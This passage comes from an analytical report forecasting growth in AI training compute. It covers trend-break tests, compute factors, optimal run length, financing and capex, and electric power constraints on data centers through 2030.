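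Growth can also outlast the technology that started it. Modis describes S-curves that follow one another, with a new product or technology taking off as the old one fills its market. Ge and colleagues model this mathematically, with overall capability as the product of several S-curves whose turning points are evenly spaced. Capability keeps growing until the last turning point, but ever more slowly, because each curve that levels off stops adding to growth. To sustain the original rate, new curves have to keep starting. A long, smooth trend shows that they started in time before, which is some reason to expect another, but the trend looks the same whether or not the next one exists.

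### Testing for a trend break

A trend break is a lasting change in the growth factor. To look for one, analysts compare a single straight line, y = a + bt, with two lines that join at a date s:

y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − s)

Here c is the change in slope after the break. The two joined lines always fit at least as well as the single line, because setting c to zero gives the single line back. Analysts therefore penalize the extra parameters, often with the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

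BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

In this formula, n is the number of data points, k is the number of parameters and RSS is the sum of squared errors. The model with the lower BIC is preferred. The joined lines have two extra parameters, c and s, which add 2 ln n to their score. To have the lower BIC, they must reduce the squared error by 9 percent with 100 data points, but by 37 percent with ten. Epoch AI's 2.5x estimate for chip sales since 2024 uses about ten quarters of data, so the joined lines would be preferred only if growth changed greatly within that period.

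The test is also easy to misuse. An analyst who notices a bend in the chart and then tests for a break at that date has in effect tried every date and kept the best. With ten independent dates, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40 percent. Neighboring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still above 5 percent. An analyst can avoid this problem by choosing the date in advance for a reason that doesn't come from the data, by using a stricter threshold that allows for the search, or by checking the broken line against data not used to fit it.

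A real change in the growth rate takes years to confirm. Suppose growth falls from 4x to 2.5x a year while a typical yearly shock stays at 0.5 on the natural-log scale. The fall is 0.47 on that scale, less than one typical shock. Averaging over several years reduces the noise, but even an analyst who knew the old rate exactly would need about three years of new data to rule out chance at the 5 percent level. By then compute would be at about a quarter of the level the old trend predicted.

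### Did AI capabilities speed up?

In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), analysts looked for breaks in four measures of AI ability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score;
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon;
- an index of mathematics tests;
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, including a single line, two joined lines, and separate lines for reasoning models and other models. To compare the curves, they fitted each one to the early data, measured its errors over the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process. This guards against choosing a curve that fits past data well only because it is flexible.

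Three of the four measures had sped up. A pair of separate lines described them best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. The fourth, WeirdML V2, showed no break, and a single line predicted it best. One possible reason is that the test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Another is that it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysts could easily have missed a break.

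The evidence for a speed-up is fairly strong in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and so train models intensively, but much weaker for AI in general. Several accelerating curves predicted the three measures almost equally well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. None of the eight curves levels off, and six can only hold their pace or accelerate. The study used them to test whether progress had sped up, and they can't show how long the faster pace will last.

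A trend can also break because of the unit of measurement. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Above that range, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's time horizon was about 4 minutes, so its successors started in this easier range, which may have made progress look faster. Training compute does not have this problem, since every FLOP counts the same.

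### How long a trend has already lasted

Another approach, which the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed in 1993, uses only the trend's age and ignores the shape of the curve. If someone observes a trend at a random moment in its life, the fraction of its life that has passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Half the time that fraction is below one half, so the trend has an even chance of lasting at least as long again. More generally, the chance that its remaining life is at least k times its present age is 1/(1 + k). The remaining life has a 50 percent chance of being between one third and three times the present age.

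Under Lindy's rule, the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. This leads to a similar conclusion, but from an assumption about lifetimes. If the share of trends that survive to age t is proportional to t^−α, the probability that a trend of age t lasts at least another s years is (t/(t + s))^α. With α = 1, this matches Gott's rule. With α = 2, the median remaining life is 41 percent of the present age. To choose α, a forecaster would need data on the lifetimes of many comparable trends.

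The answer also depends on when the trend began. If growth in the training compute of notable models began in 2010, it has lasted nearly 17 years, and Gott's rule gives an 81 percent chance that it will last at least four more. That chance falls to 64 percent for the fivefold yearly growth for leading language models, which dates from 2020, and to 43 percent for the 2.5x growth in chip sales, which dates from 2024.

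People probably do not observe these trends at a random moment. Many began forecasting compute because training runs had become large and expensive, which is more likely to happen late in a trend than early. Sandberg and colleagues also warn about applying the same reasoning to the ceiling. An S-curve spends most of its time near zero or near its ceiling, so compute is unlikely to be halfway up at any given moment, but its present level still gives some information about how high it can rise.

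Gott's rule also assumes that the forecaster knows nothing about what will end the trend, so knowledge of a specific limit overrides it. If the two developers in the earlier example had already kept up their pace for a decade, Gott's rule would give them an even chance of keeping it up for another. But at that pace they would own all the world's AI compute after 5.6 years, or after 3.4 years if the world's stock grew only 2.5x a year.

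## The factors behind compute growth, and which can only be used up once

To find specific limits, forecasters break training compute into the factors that produce it:

training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × fraction of peak speed achieved × length of the run

The earlier estimate for 30,000 H100 chips running for 45 days was a product of this kind. The number of chips depends on money:

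number of chips = spending ÷ price per chip × share given to training

If a chip costs twice as much as another and is twice as fast, a fixed budget buys the same computing power with either. The computing power a budget buys therefore depends only on the ratio of speed to price, which economists call price-performance.

When a total is the product of several quantities, its yearly growth factor is the product of theirs. A developer that uses twice as many chips, each 1.5 times as fast, for 1.2 times as long performs 2 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 3.6 times as many operations. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each factor's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total growth factor. Here, doubling the number of chips accounts for ln 2 / ln 3.6, or 54 percent, of the growth.

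Spending and price-performance have no fixed maximum. The other factors do, and once developers reach it, that factor adds nothing more to growth.

### The measured split

Epoch AI fitted a separate trend line to each factor for models released since 2018 that were among the ten largest when they came out.

| Factor | Growth factor (10th to 90th percentile) | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x (1.50x to 1.91x) | 40% |
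| Length of the run | 1.53x (1.37x to 1.71x) | 33% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41x (1.36x to 1.48x) | 27% |

The growth rates of the three factors multiply to 3.6x a year, but training compute grew 4.2x a year. The gap arises mainly because developers disclose different details for different models. Among models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3x a year. Epoch AI left out the fraction of peak speed at which chips run, which it could estimate for only 22 models. That fraction grew about 1.1x a year and would account for about 7 percent of the growth in compute.

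Epoch AI found that training runs for the largest language models since 2020 grew longer more slowly, at 1.4x a year. Longer runs therefore supplied only about a fifth of the 5x annual growth in these models' compute, compared with a third of the growth since 2018. If chip speed kept improving at 1.41x a year, the number of chips must have grown about 2.5x a year and supplied more than half of the total growth.

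### Why runs longer than about nine months are wasteful

Starting a training run earlier gives it more time before a given deadline. Starting later gives the developer better chips and better training methods. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, calculated where the two effects balance. Suppose that what a dollar can buy improves at a continuous rate g. A run of L years has to start L years before the deadline, so its useful output is proportional to

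L × e^(−gL)

The first term grows with the length of the run, while the second shrinks because a longer run has to start earlier, with older technology. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best length, L = 1/g, so the best run is shorter when progress is faster.

The best length for a training run depends heavily on which kinds of progress are counted. Sevilla and colleagues calculated a best length of 3.6 years when only chip price-performance improves (g = 0.281), 1.2 years when algorithms improve too, and 6.5 months when budgets also grow. But a developer that can add newly bought chips during a run can benefit from a growing budget without delaying the start. In May 2026 they added a version of the model that allows this, in which the best length is 10.2 months. Changing the training method during a run is harder, so progress in algorithms remains a strong reason to wait.

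Epoch AI later updated the inputs, assuming that algorithms improve 3x a year (so the same result needs a third as much compute) and that chip price-performance improves 1.35x a year. This gives g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40 and a best run length of 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, with a 90 percent interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If run length grows 1.4x a year, it reaches this limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Part of that interval has already passed, so some developers may be at the limit now.

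The limit on run length is gradual. By the same formula, a 12-month run loses only 6 percent of the useful output per dollar, a 17-month run loses 26 percent, and a two-year run loses more than half. These losses take improvements in algorithms into account. A longer run still performs more operations, so a developer could pass a compute threshold by extending its run, but it would get a worse model for its money.

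Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* instead uses a limit of one year and projects that training runs will reach it around 2029. Fixing run length at one year reduced the growth of training compute from 4.8x to 3.2x.

Several practical problems favor even shorter runs. Chips fail, bugs force developers to discard work, and rivals release new models. When Meta trained its OPT language model, failures kept its engineers from running 128 machines for more than a day or two at a time. Companies that rent a small part of a cloud provider's capacity are also better off renting many chips briefly, just before the deadline. This applies less to the largest developers, which rent so much capacity that they sign multi-year leases.

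If run length stops growing and nothing replaces it, annual compute growth falls from 5x to 5 / 1.4 = 3.6x. If that happens in May 2027, the projected date for a 2 × 10^29 FLOP run moves from the start of 2030 to autumn 2030. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster, in larger data centers or across several of them. Google spread training across data centers for Gemini 2.5 Pro, as did OpenAI for GPT-4.5.

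### Precision, efficiency and the share given to training

Chips get faster partly because they work with less precise numbers. Epoch AI notes that halving the number of bits usually roughly doubles a chip's peak speed, as in the move from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. Moving to 4 bits would double it again. After that only 2 bits and 1 bit remain, and numbers that coarse can't easily record the small adjustments that training makes. Some developers still have most of this gain ahead of them. Denain and Wu (2026) examined the models of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, and found only one whose developer reported training it with 8-bit numbers.

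The fraction of their peak speed that chips reach in practice can't exceed 100 percent, and it may well fall. Reinforcement learning requires a model to generate many attempts at each task, which uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does. As developers shift compute toward reinforcement learning, the same chips will perform fewer operations per second.

A larger share of a company's compute could also go to the final training run. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took only about 10 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The share was 12 percent at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the final runs' share of operations was probably higher than their share of spending.

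Using a larger share of a company's compute for training runs would mean fewer experiments or fewer chips for paying customers. Companies have reasons to lower that share instead, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. In AI 2027's compute forecast, training runs also take a smaller share of the leading company's compute, as more goes to experiments and generating training data.

### A growing share of the world's compute

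A company can also grow faster than the world's compute stock by taking a larger share of it. In May 2026 Josh You of Epoch AI calculated how long this could continue. If a group of companies grows by a factor g each year while the world grows by w, then after t years its share is

share(t) = starting share × (g/w)^t

In the earlier example, the two leading developers start with a 20 percent share and grow 4x a year while the total grows 3x, so their share reaches about 80 percent within five years.

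The starting figure is realistic. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 2.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That was 18 percent of the chips in operation if installation took three months, or 24 percent if it took six. The assumed growth of the world's stock may be too high, since Epoch AI now estimates that quarterly additions grow 2.5x a year. If the stock also grows at that rate, the two companies' share passes 50 percent after two years instead of 3.2.

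Each company has even less room to grow if several expand at once. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 percent of the chips in operation, assuming a one-quarter delay. If all five quadrupled their compute each year while the world's stock grew 2.5x, they would need the entire stock by early 2028.

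Taking over existing compute is also expensive. Cloud providers have committed much of their capacity in long contracts, so a company that needs more at short notice may have to pay a current user to give up some of theirs. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. The deal increased Anthropic's compute without increasing the world's total.

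The next table shows how much growth these one-time gains could still add. The levels are rough, and the upper ones are deliberately extreme. The last column is ln(gain) / ln 5, converted to months.

| Factor | Level now | Upper level | One-time gain | Months of growth at 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run length | 7.5 months | 12 months | 1.6x | 3.5 |
| Fraction of peak speed | 40% | 100% | 2.5x | 7 |
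| Numerical precision | 16 bits | 4 bits | 4x | 10 |
| Final runs' share of research compute | 10% | 50% | 5x | 12 |
| Top two companies' share of world compute | 20% | 100% | 5x | 12 |

Together, these one-time factors would multiply training compute by 400, equivalent to 3.7 years of growth at 5x per year. No developer could achieve the full increase. A realistic forecast might include a quarter of those 3.7 years, which would still be enough to hide a slowdown in the other factors for almost a year.

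### Whether spending can keep up

Without one-time gains, compute growth has to come from higher spending and better price-performance. Most of the money comes from five large cloud and internet companies: Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. According to Epoch AI, their capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on lasting assets such as chips and buildings, grew about 70 percent a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before such investment, grew 23 percent a year over the same period. If those trends continue, capex will overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. The companies would then have to fund any further increase from savings, borrowing or the sale of new shares.

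Epoch AI's trend lines implied that capex would exceed operating cash flow in early 2027 at Alphabet and in the third quarter of 2027 at Meta, but both companies reached that point sooner. *AI“资本局”* (Dong, 2026) reports that Alphabet's capex exceeded its operating cash flow in the second quarter of 2026, and *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reports the same for Meta one quarter later. Meta still had more than $82 billion in cash and securities, but its shares fell 7 percent after it raised the lower end of its spending forecast for 2026 and declined to give one for 2027.

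So far, investors have supplied the difference. By June 2026 the five companies had raised $255 billion from new debt and shares, more than twice the total for all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). Dong cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that large cloud companies' capex will exceed $1.2 trillion in 2027, against operating cash flow of about $1 trillion. That would leave a gap of about $200 billion, which investors have already shown they can cover. But if capex then grew 70 percent a year and cash flow 23 percent, the gap would be about $800 billion in 2028 and $2 trillion in 2029.

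AI developers have found other ways to borrow. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic, with less than $9 billion in annualized revenue, announced a $50 billion construction plan in November 2025. Lenders have since committed nearly that much, including up to $34.5 billion to a company created to buy Google's TPU chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt. The remaining $4.5 billion lacks that protection and carries 8.5 percent interest, compared with 5.75 percent on most of the protected debt.

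Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on leading developers. The Anthropic case supports this conclusion for the next year or two, but it is weaker evidence about later years because Broadcom's ability to cover losses depends partly on the same AI boom. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts of capacity through 2028. A one-gigawatt data center costs about $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so 20 gigawatts would cost about $760 billion, roughly 15 times the debt raised for Anthropic.

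The developers' own compute budgets are growing faster than capex. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that compute spending was growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. Anthropic's spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. If price-performance improved at its usual 1.35x a year, the compute they could buy would grow 5.4x a year at Anthropic and 4.1x at OpenAI. But by May 2026 strong demand had raised the hourly price of renting a chip by about 30 percent, and with that increase four times the money buys only 3.1 times as many chip-hours.

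### Does 4x growth require a transformed economy?

You argues that once the leading companies can no longer increase their share of the world's compute, they can't keep growing 4x a year unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth. The world's compute would then also have to grow 4x a year, and better chips would supply only part of that. If price-performance improves 1.35x a year, capex would have to grow by 4 / 1.35, or about threefold, each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $3 trillion in 2028, $9 trillion in 2029 and $27 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of current annual world output. In early 2026, investment in computing infrastructure was 1.4 percent of US GDP, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

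Even today's pace of spending growth would be hard to sustain. The Next Web (2026) reported that analysts expected about $730 billion of AI capital spending in 2026. At 70 percent annual growth, that would reach about $6 trillion in 2030.

The main reply is that AI revenue could fund the spending. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026. If revenue triples every year, developers can triple their compute spending each year without using a larger share of their revenue. Because chips also improve, compute would then grow about 4x a year.

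The table compares three rates of spending growth. It holds all the one-time factors constant and starts from GPT-6 Astra.

| Spending grows as fast as | Spending | Compute | 2 × 10^29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five companies' operating cash flow | 1.23x | 1.7x | 2037 |
| Their capex since 2023 | 1.7x | 2.3x | early 2033 |
| AI revenue, if it keeps tripling | 3x | 4.1x | mid-2030 |

Recent results make the last row less certain. Anthropic's annualized revenue had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026, but its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, an annual rate of only $68 billion. Nolan (2026) reported the slowdown in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, based on the company's updated stock-market filing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. One quarter is too little evidence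 to settle the matter, but the reply holds only if revenue keeps tripling for years.

Anthropic has made commitments that depend on rapid growth. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that the company had promised to buy $895.4 billion of compute. Earning that much revenue would take 13 years at its third-quarter pace, or about two and a half years if revenue tripled every year. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, which gives it time to adjust. But a company that misses its revenue forecast by a wide margin will have to renegotiate its contracts or pay for chips it can't use profitably.

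Fast revenue growth would postpone the limit You describes without removing it. If the two developers' revenue tripled every year from $105 billion, it would reach $8.5 trillion by August 2030, around 8 percent of today's world output. An AI industry that large would mean the economy had already been transformed. Both sides can therefore agree that 4x growth could last a few more years, but could continue into the 2030s only if AI becomes a large share of the economy.

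If capital spending stops rising, compute will grow more slowly but will not stop growing, because companies keep adding chips to those they already have. Suppose the world's stock of compute has just tripled in a year, and spending then stays flat while price-performance improves 1.35x a year. If no chips wear out, the stock grows 1.9x in the first year, 1.6x in the second and 1.5x in the third. That is almost fivefold growth over three years, compared with 64-fold at 4x a year.

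## Electric power as a limit

A developer that can pay for chips also needs electricity to run them, and a new power supply often takes longer to build than the data center that will use it. Forecasters check whether a compute forecast is feasible by converting it into a power forecast and comparing it with what power companies can deliver.

### From operations to gigawatts

A training run's power demand is the number of chips multiplied by the power each one needs. An H100 draws up to 700 watts by itself, and its share of the server, network and cooling raises that to about 1,700 watts. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, on 16,000 H100s, so the run needed about 27 megawatts (MW).

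In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the power demand of the largest training run in 2030 by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP and drew 27 MW. At a growth rate of 4x a year, the largest run in 2030 would take 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which is 5,000 times as much. Power demand would grow much less. Chips had been improving by 1.28x a year in operations per watt, which would reduce the power needed by a factor of 4 by 2030. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would halve it again. Epoch AI also expected runs to last three times as long, so a developer would need only a third as many chips at once. Together these changes would reduce power demand by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts (5,000 / 24 × 27 MW).

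Lower precision and longer runs account for a factor of 6 out of the 24, and both are one-time gains. If runs stayed at Llama's 72 days, the same compute would need about 17 GW.

A later calculation supports the 6 GW figure. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, from October 2025, estimates that 10 GW of Nvidia's GB200 systems could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. At that rate, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 15 GW if it lasted 8.6 months, the best length in Epoch AI's earlier estimate. Four more years of improvement in chips' energy efficiency, at 1.33x to 1.4x a year, would reduce this to 4 or 5 GW.

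The same reasoning works for growth rates:

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)

Epoch AI applied this formula in *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper written with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit funded largely by electric utilities. The paper assumes that each year training compute grows 4.2x (interval 3.6x to 4.9x), efficiency improves 1.33x to 1.52x and runs become 1.1x to 1.2x longer. In a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values from these ranges, power demand grew 2.6x a year (range 2.2x to 2.9x). Starting from about 100 MW in early 2025, the largest runs would need 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030.

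Power demand had previously grown 2.2x a year. The forecast is higher mainly because it assumes that run length will grow more slowly and that developers will make up for this with larger clusters of chips. EPRI acknowledges that developers might accept slower compute growth instead. The range describes only demand. Epoch AI did not model in detail whether anyone could supply this much power by 2030, and warned that the upper end might not be feasible.

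GPT-6 Astra's training run allows a rough check of the forecast. OpenAI planned its site in Abilene, Texas, to run 400,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs on 1.2 GW, or 3 kilowatts per GPU. OpenAI said it trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, which would have needed at least 300 MW at that ratio. The forecast implies 350 to 550 MW by September 2026, so the run could have been on trend, but OpenAI gave only a minimum number of GPUs.

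### What limits the supply

US power plants have a total capacity of about 1,200 GW, so a 6 GW training run would use half a percent of it. Delivering that much power to one place is harder. Aluminum smelters, among the largest industrial users of electricity, need around 1 GW. The largest US power plant, the Grand Coulee Dam, can generate 6.8 GW. In 2024 the nearly 300 data centers of Northern Virginia, the largest cluster in the country, had grid connections totaling about 5 GW.

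Companies can build gas and solar plants in under two years, but connecting them takes longer. According to Epoch AI's 2024 report, a new transmission line typically took about ten years, new power plants waited five years on average to join the grid, and a transformer could take two years to arrive. Grid operators took more than 55 months to process data centers' requests for connections of 200 MW or more, so a developer that applied in December 2026 and waited 55 months would get its answer in mid-2031. Even the highest-capacity transmission corridors in the United States carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances.

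Some regions are also short of power plants. PJM runs the grid for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, including Northern Virginia. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* reports that in 2025 PJM could not buy enough future generating capacity to meet projected demand.

Many developers avoid the wait by generating power on site, usually from natural gas. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) cites xAI, which installed gas turbines and opened a 140 MW data center in 122 days. Larger sites need a major gas pipeline as well as more turbines, and only a few manufacturers make large turbines. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than 1 GW of off-grid power. The United States has built gas plants quickly before, adding a net 250 GW between 2000 and 2010.

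Cost is a smaller obstacle than time. A gas plant costs $900 to $2,500 per kilowatt, while the H100s that a kilowatt can run cost about $17,000. Epoch AI calculated that building and running the necessary gas plants would add about 20 percent to a developer's hardware costs. That share would rise to 40 percent by 2030, because a dollar's worth of chips will need more power as chips get cheaper. Developers can therefore outbid most other customers for electricity. By December 2025, Epoch AI's researchers were arguing that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought, according to the organization's *AI energy use*. Their case is convincing for turbines, batteries and solar panels, which manufacturers can produce in greater numbers if buyers pay more. It is weaker for transmission lines, where permits and political opposition cause much of the delay.

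Grids also have spare capacity outside peak hours. In a 2025 study, Norris and colleagues found that existing US grids had room for 76 GW of new data centers if those data centers reduced their power use for about 22 hours a year. Few data centers have arranged to do this, and Ostrovsky notes that the technical challenges are significant.

### Spreading one run over several sites

A developer can also split a training run among sites that each have a smaller power supply. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers after each batch of data. In data parallelism, every site keeps a copy of the model and processes part of each batch. The sites then combine their adjustments so that all copies stay identical.

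Epoch AI estimated what this would require for a 10 GW training run. It chose 23 gas plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 MW to spare, and connected them in a hypothetical network with 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber. The model would train on 1.8 million batches in 100 days, or one every 4.8 seconds. Exchanging the adjustments would take about a quarter of a second per batch and lengthen the run by at most 5 percent. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

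Developers have already split training across data centers on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 at several sites close together, and Nvidia has trained a model in two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that Microsoft and Google are building linked data centers of about a gigawatt each. Still, Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get enough power. Long-distance links add points of failure, every site needs its own permits, and future training methods might require more communication than the links can carry.

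Splitting a run avoids the limits of a local grid connection, but it does not reduce the total power required. The spare capacity in Epoch AI's example is also not always available. The largest plant, Rock Springs in Maryland, produces 2 percent of what it could in a year because it runs only at times of peak demand. A data center that relied on it would have to shut down or use backup power at those times. Rival developers would also compete for the same spare capacity.

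### The 2024 ranges and the sites of late 2026

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that a single campus could have 1 to 5 GW of power by 2030, enough for a training run of 1 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP. It estimated that a network of sites across the United States could have 2 to 45 GW, enough for 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is near the top of the first FLOP range and, on a logarithmic scale, in the middle of the second.

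The network estimate started from total US data center capacity of about 40 GW. At 15 percent growth a year, this would reach 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company had a third of that and used 80 percent of its share for one training run, the run would have 8 GW. Varying these assumptions produced the range of 2 to 45 GW.

The 2030 figure of 30 GW for AI in the United States now looks too low. Epoch AI estimated that AI data centers worldwide already had a capacity of about 30 GW by the end of 2025. It multiplied the rated power of the chips sold by 2.5 to cover servers, networking and cooling. If half of those chips were in the United States, the share that EPRI's white paper assumed, the country already had about 15 GW, half the 2030 figure, with more than four years to go.

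The largest single site has also already reached the low end of the range forecast for 2030. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Indiana site that Amazon built for Anthropic first, at 1,037 MW in November 2026, followed by Colossus 2 at 946 MW and Abilene at 824 MW. These figures cover only the computing hardware, and cooling and other losses typically add 20 to 40 percent. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the three sites is uncertain.

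The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3x a year. This is near the low end of the 2.2x to 2.9x annual growth forecast for the largest training runs. The largest site's computing capacity has grown 3.3x a year, so capacity per unit of power has grown about 1.4x a year, which matches the rate at which leading AI chips have become more efficient.

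Construction plans suggest slower growth. The largest site on Epoch AI's list of future data centers, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should have 2.26 GW of computing hardware by the second quarter of 2028. Doubling every ten months from the present record would require about 3.6 GW by then. The list includes only projects already under construction, so a larger site could still appear. But even a single gigawatt has a lead time of about two years, so the developer would have to start soon and build unusually fast.

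Even if Microsoft gave the whole Fairwater campus to one run of 8.6 months, it would allow only about 3.5 × 10^28 FLOP with 2025 chips, or 7 × 10^28 with chips twice as efficient. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP before 2030 will therefore probably need either a campus that nobody has started building or several linked sites. OpenAI's Stargate project might provide the linked sites. In April 2026 Epoch AI projected that Stargate's seven US sites would have more than 9 GW by 2029. If OpenAI could spare all seven and link them for a run of the same length, they would allow about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP with 2025 chips and over 2 × 10^29 with chips twice as efficient.

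### How much capacity will open in 2027

Forecasts of how much data center capacity the world will add in 2027 differ by almost a factor of two. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data center construction, had forecast 43 GW. Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter called that too aggressive and expected about 25 GW. SemiAnalysis analysts Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) defended the forecast in *Datacenters 2027* and put the figure at about 50 GW.

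SemiAnalysis, which counts individual projects, reports 60 GW under construction. More than 24 GW of this is at 40 campuses that should open in 2027. Most of these campuses are more than half finished, with cooling and electrical equipment already in place outside. Several hundred other sites are also at an advanced stage. Developers have signed nearly $1 trillion of binding leases in 2026, which makes them less likely to abandon projects. By SemiAnalysis's account, Gerstner gave no count of his own and relied on a "hunch" about how much builders could finish.

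SemiAnalysis's count is better evidence than Gerstner's hunch. If the 40 campuses open on time, they will almost reach his total of 25 GW by themselves. For his figure to be right, about 40 percent of the 43 GW that SemiAnalysis forecasts would have to be delayed until 2028 or later. Delays on that scale are possible, since builders face shortages of workers, equipment and money, but SemiAnalysis says its forecast already allows for delays. SemiAnalysis does have a commercial interest, since it sells access to the database behind the forecast and repeatedly invites readers of the article to subscribe. Gerstner's firm invests in technology companies, but it would not obviously benefit from a low forecast.

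The disagreement makes less difference to dates than one might expect from the two figures. If the world added 25 GW a year from the start of 2027, the total added would reach 43 GW in September 2028, about nine months later than SemiAnalysis forecasts.

Forecasters also disagree about what will be scarce. Ontiveros and colleagues think that memory and processor chips may replace power and data centers as the main constraint in 2027 and 2028. Gartner, a business research and advisory firm, has warned that access to power rather than chips may be the limit by 2030 (Amir, 2026, *Could data center growth halt by 2030?*, TechRadar). Both could be right, because a rush to finish data centers could cause a chip shortage first while using up the easiest sources of power.

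### Official and industry forecasts for 2030

Most energy researchers forecast electricity use over a year, in terawatt-hours (TWh), instead of capacity. A constant load of 1 GW uses 8.76 TWh in a year. Data centers use about 40 to 60 percent of their full capacity on average, according to estimates Epoch AI collected in 2024, so a forecast of average use will look far lower than a forecast of capacity for the same buildings.

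The International Energy Agency (IEA) makes the most cautious of the main forecasts. Its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that the world's data centers will use 950 TWh in 2030, about double the 485 TWh they used in 2025. Although investment has risen, the agency changed its projection little from a year earlier because of bottlenecks in energy and technology supply chains, according to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026).

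*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that data centers in the United States alone will use 649 TWh, or 11.8 percent of the country's electricity. The team, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government research center, calculated this from expected shipments of chips and servers. They did not model whether the grid can supply that much. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) bases its scenarios on construction projects. The low scenario assumes that by 2030 developers will finish most of the projects under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning. The high scenario includes all of both groups and 30 percent of those in early planning.

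S&P Global (2026) publishes a forecast by 451 Research, its market research unit, of how much grid power US data centers will need. The forecast includes cryptocurrency mining, which the Berkeley team leaves out.

| Forecast | What it covers | Starting level | 2030 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | World, electricity used | 485 TWh (2025) | 950 TWh | 1.14x |
| Smith and colleagues | US, electricity used | 192 TWh (2024) | 649 TWh (521 to 843) | 1.23x |
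| EPRI | US, electricity used | 177 to 192 TWh (2024) | 380 to 790 TWh | 1.13x to 1.27x |
| S&P Global | US, grid power, including crypto | 64 GW (2025) | 183 GW | 1.23x |

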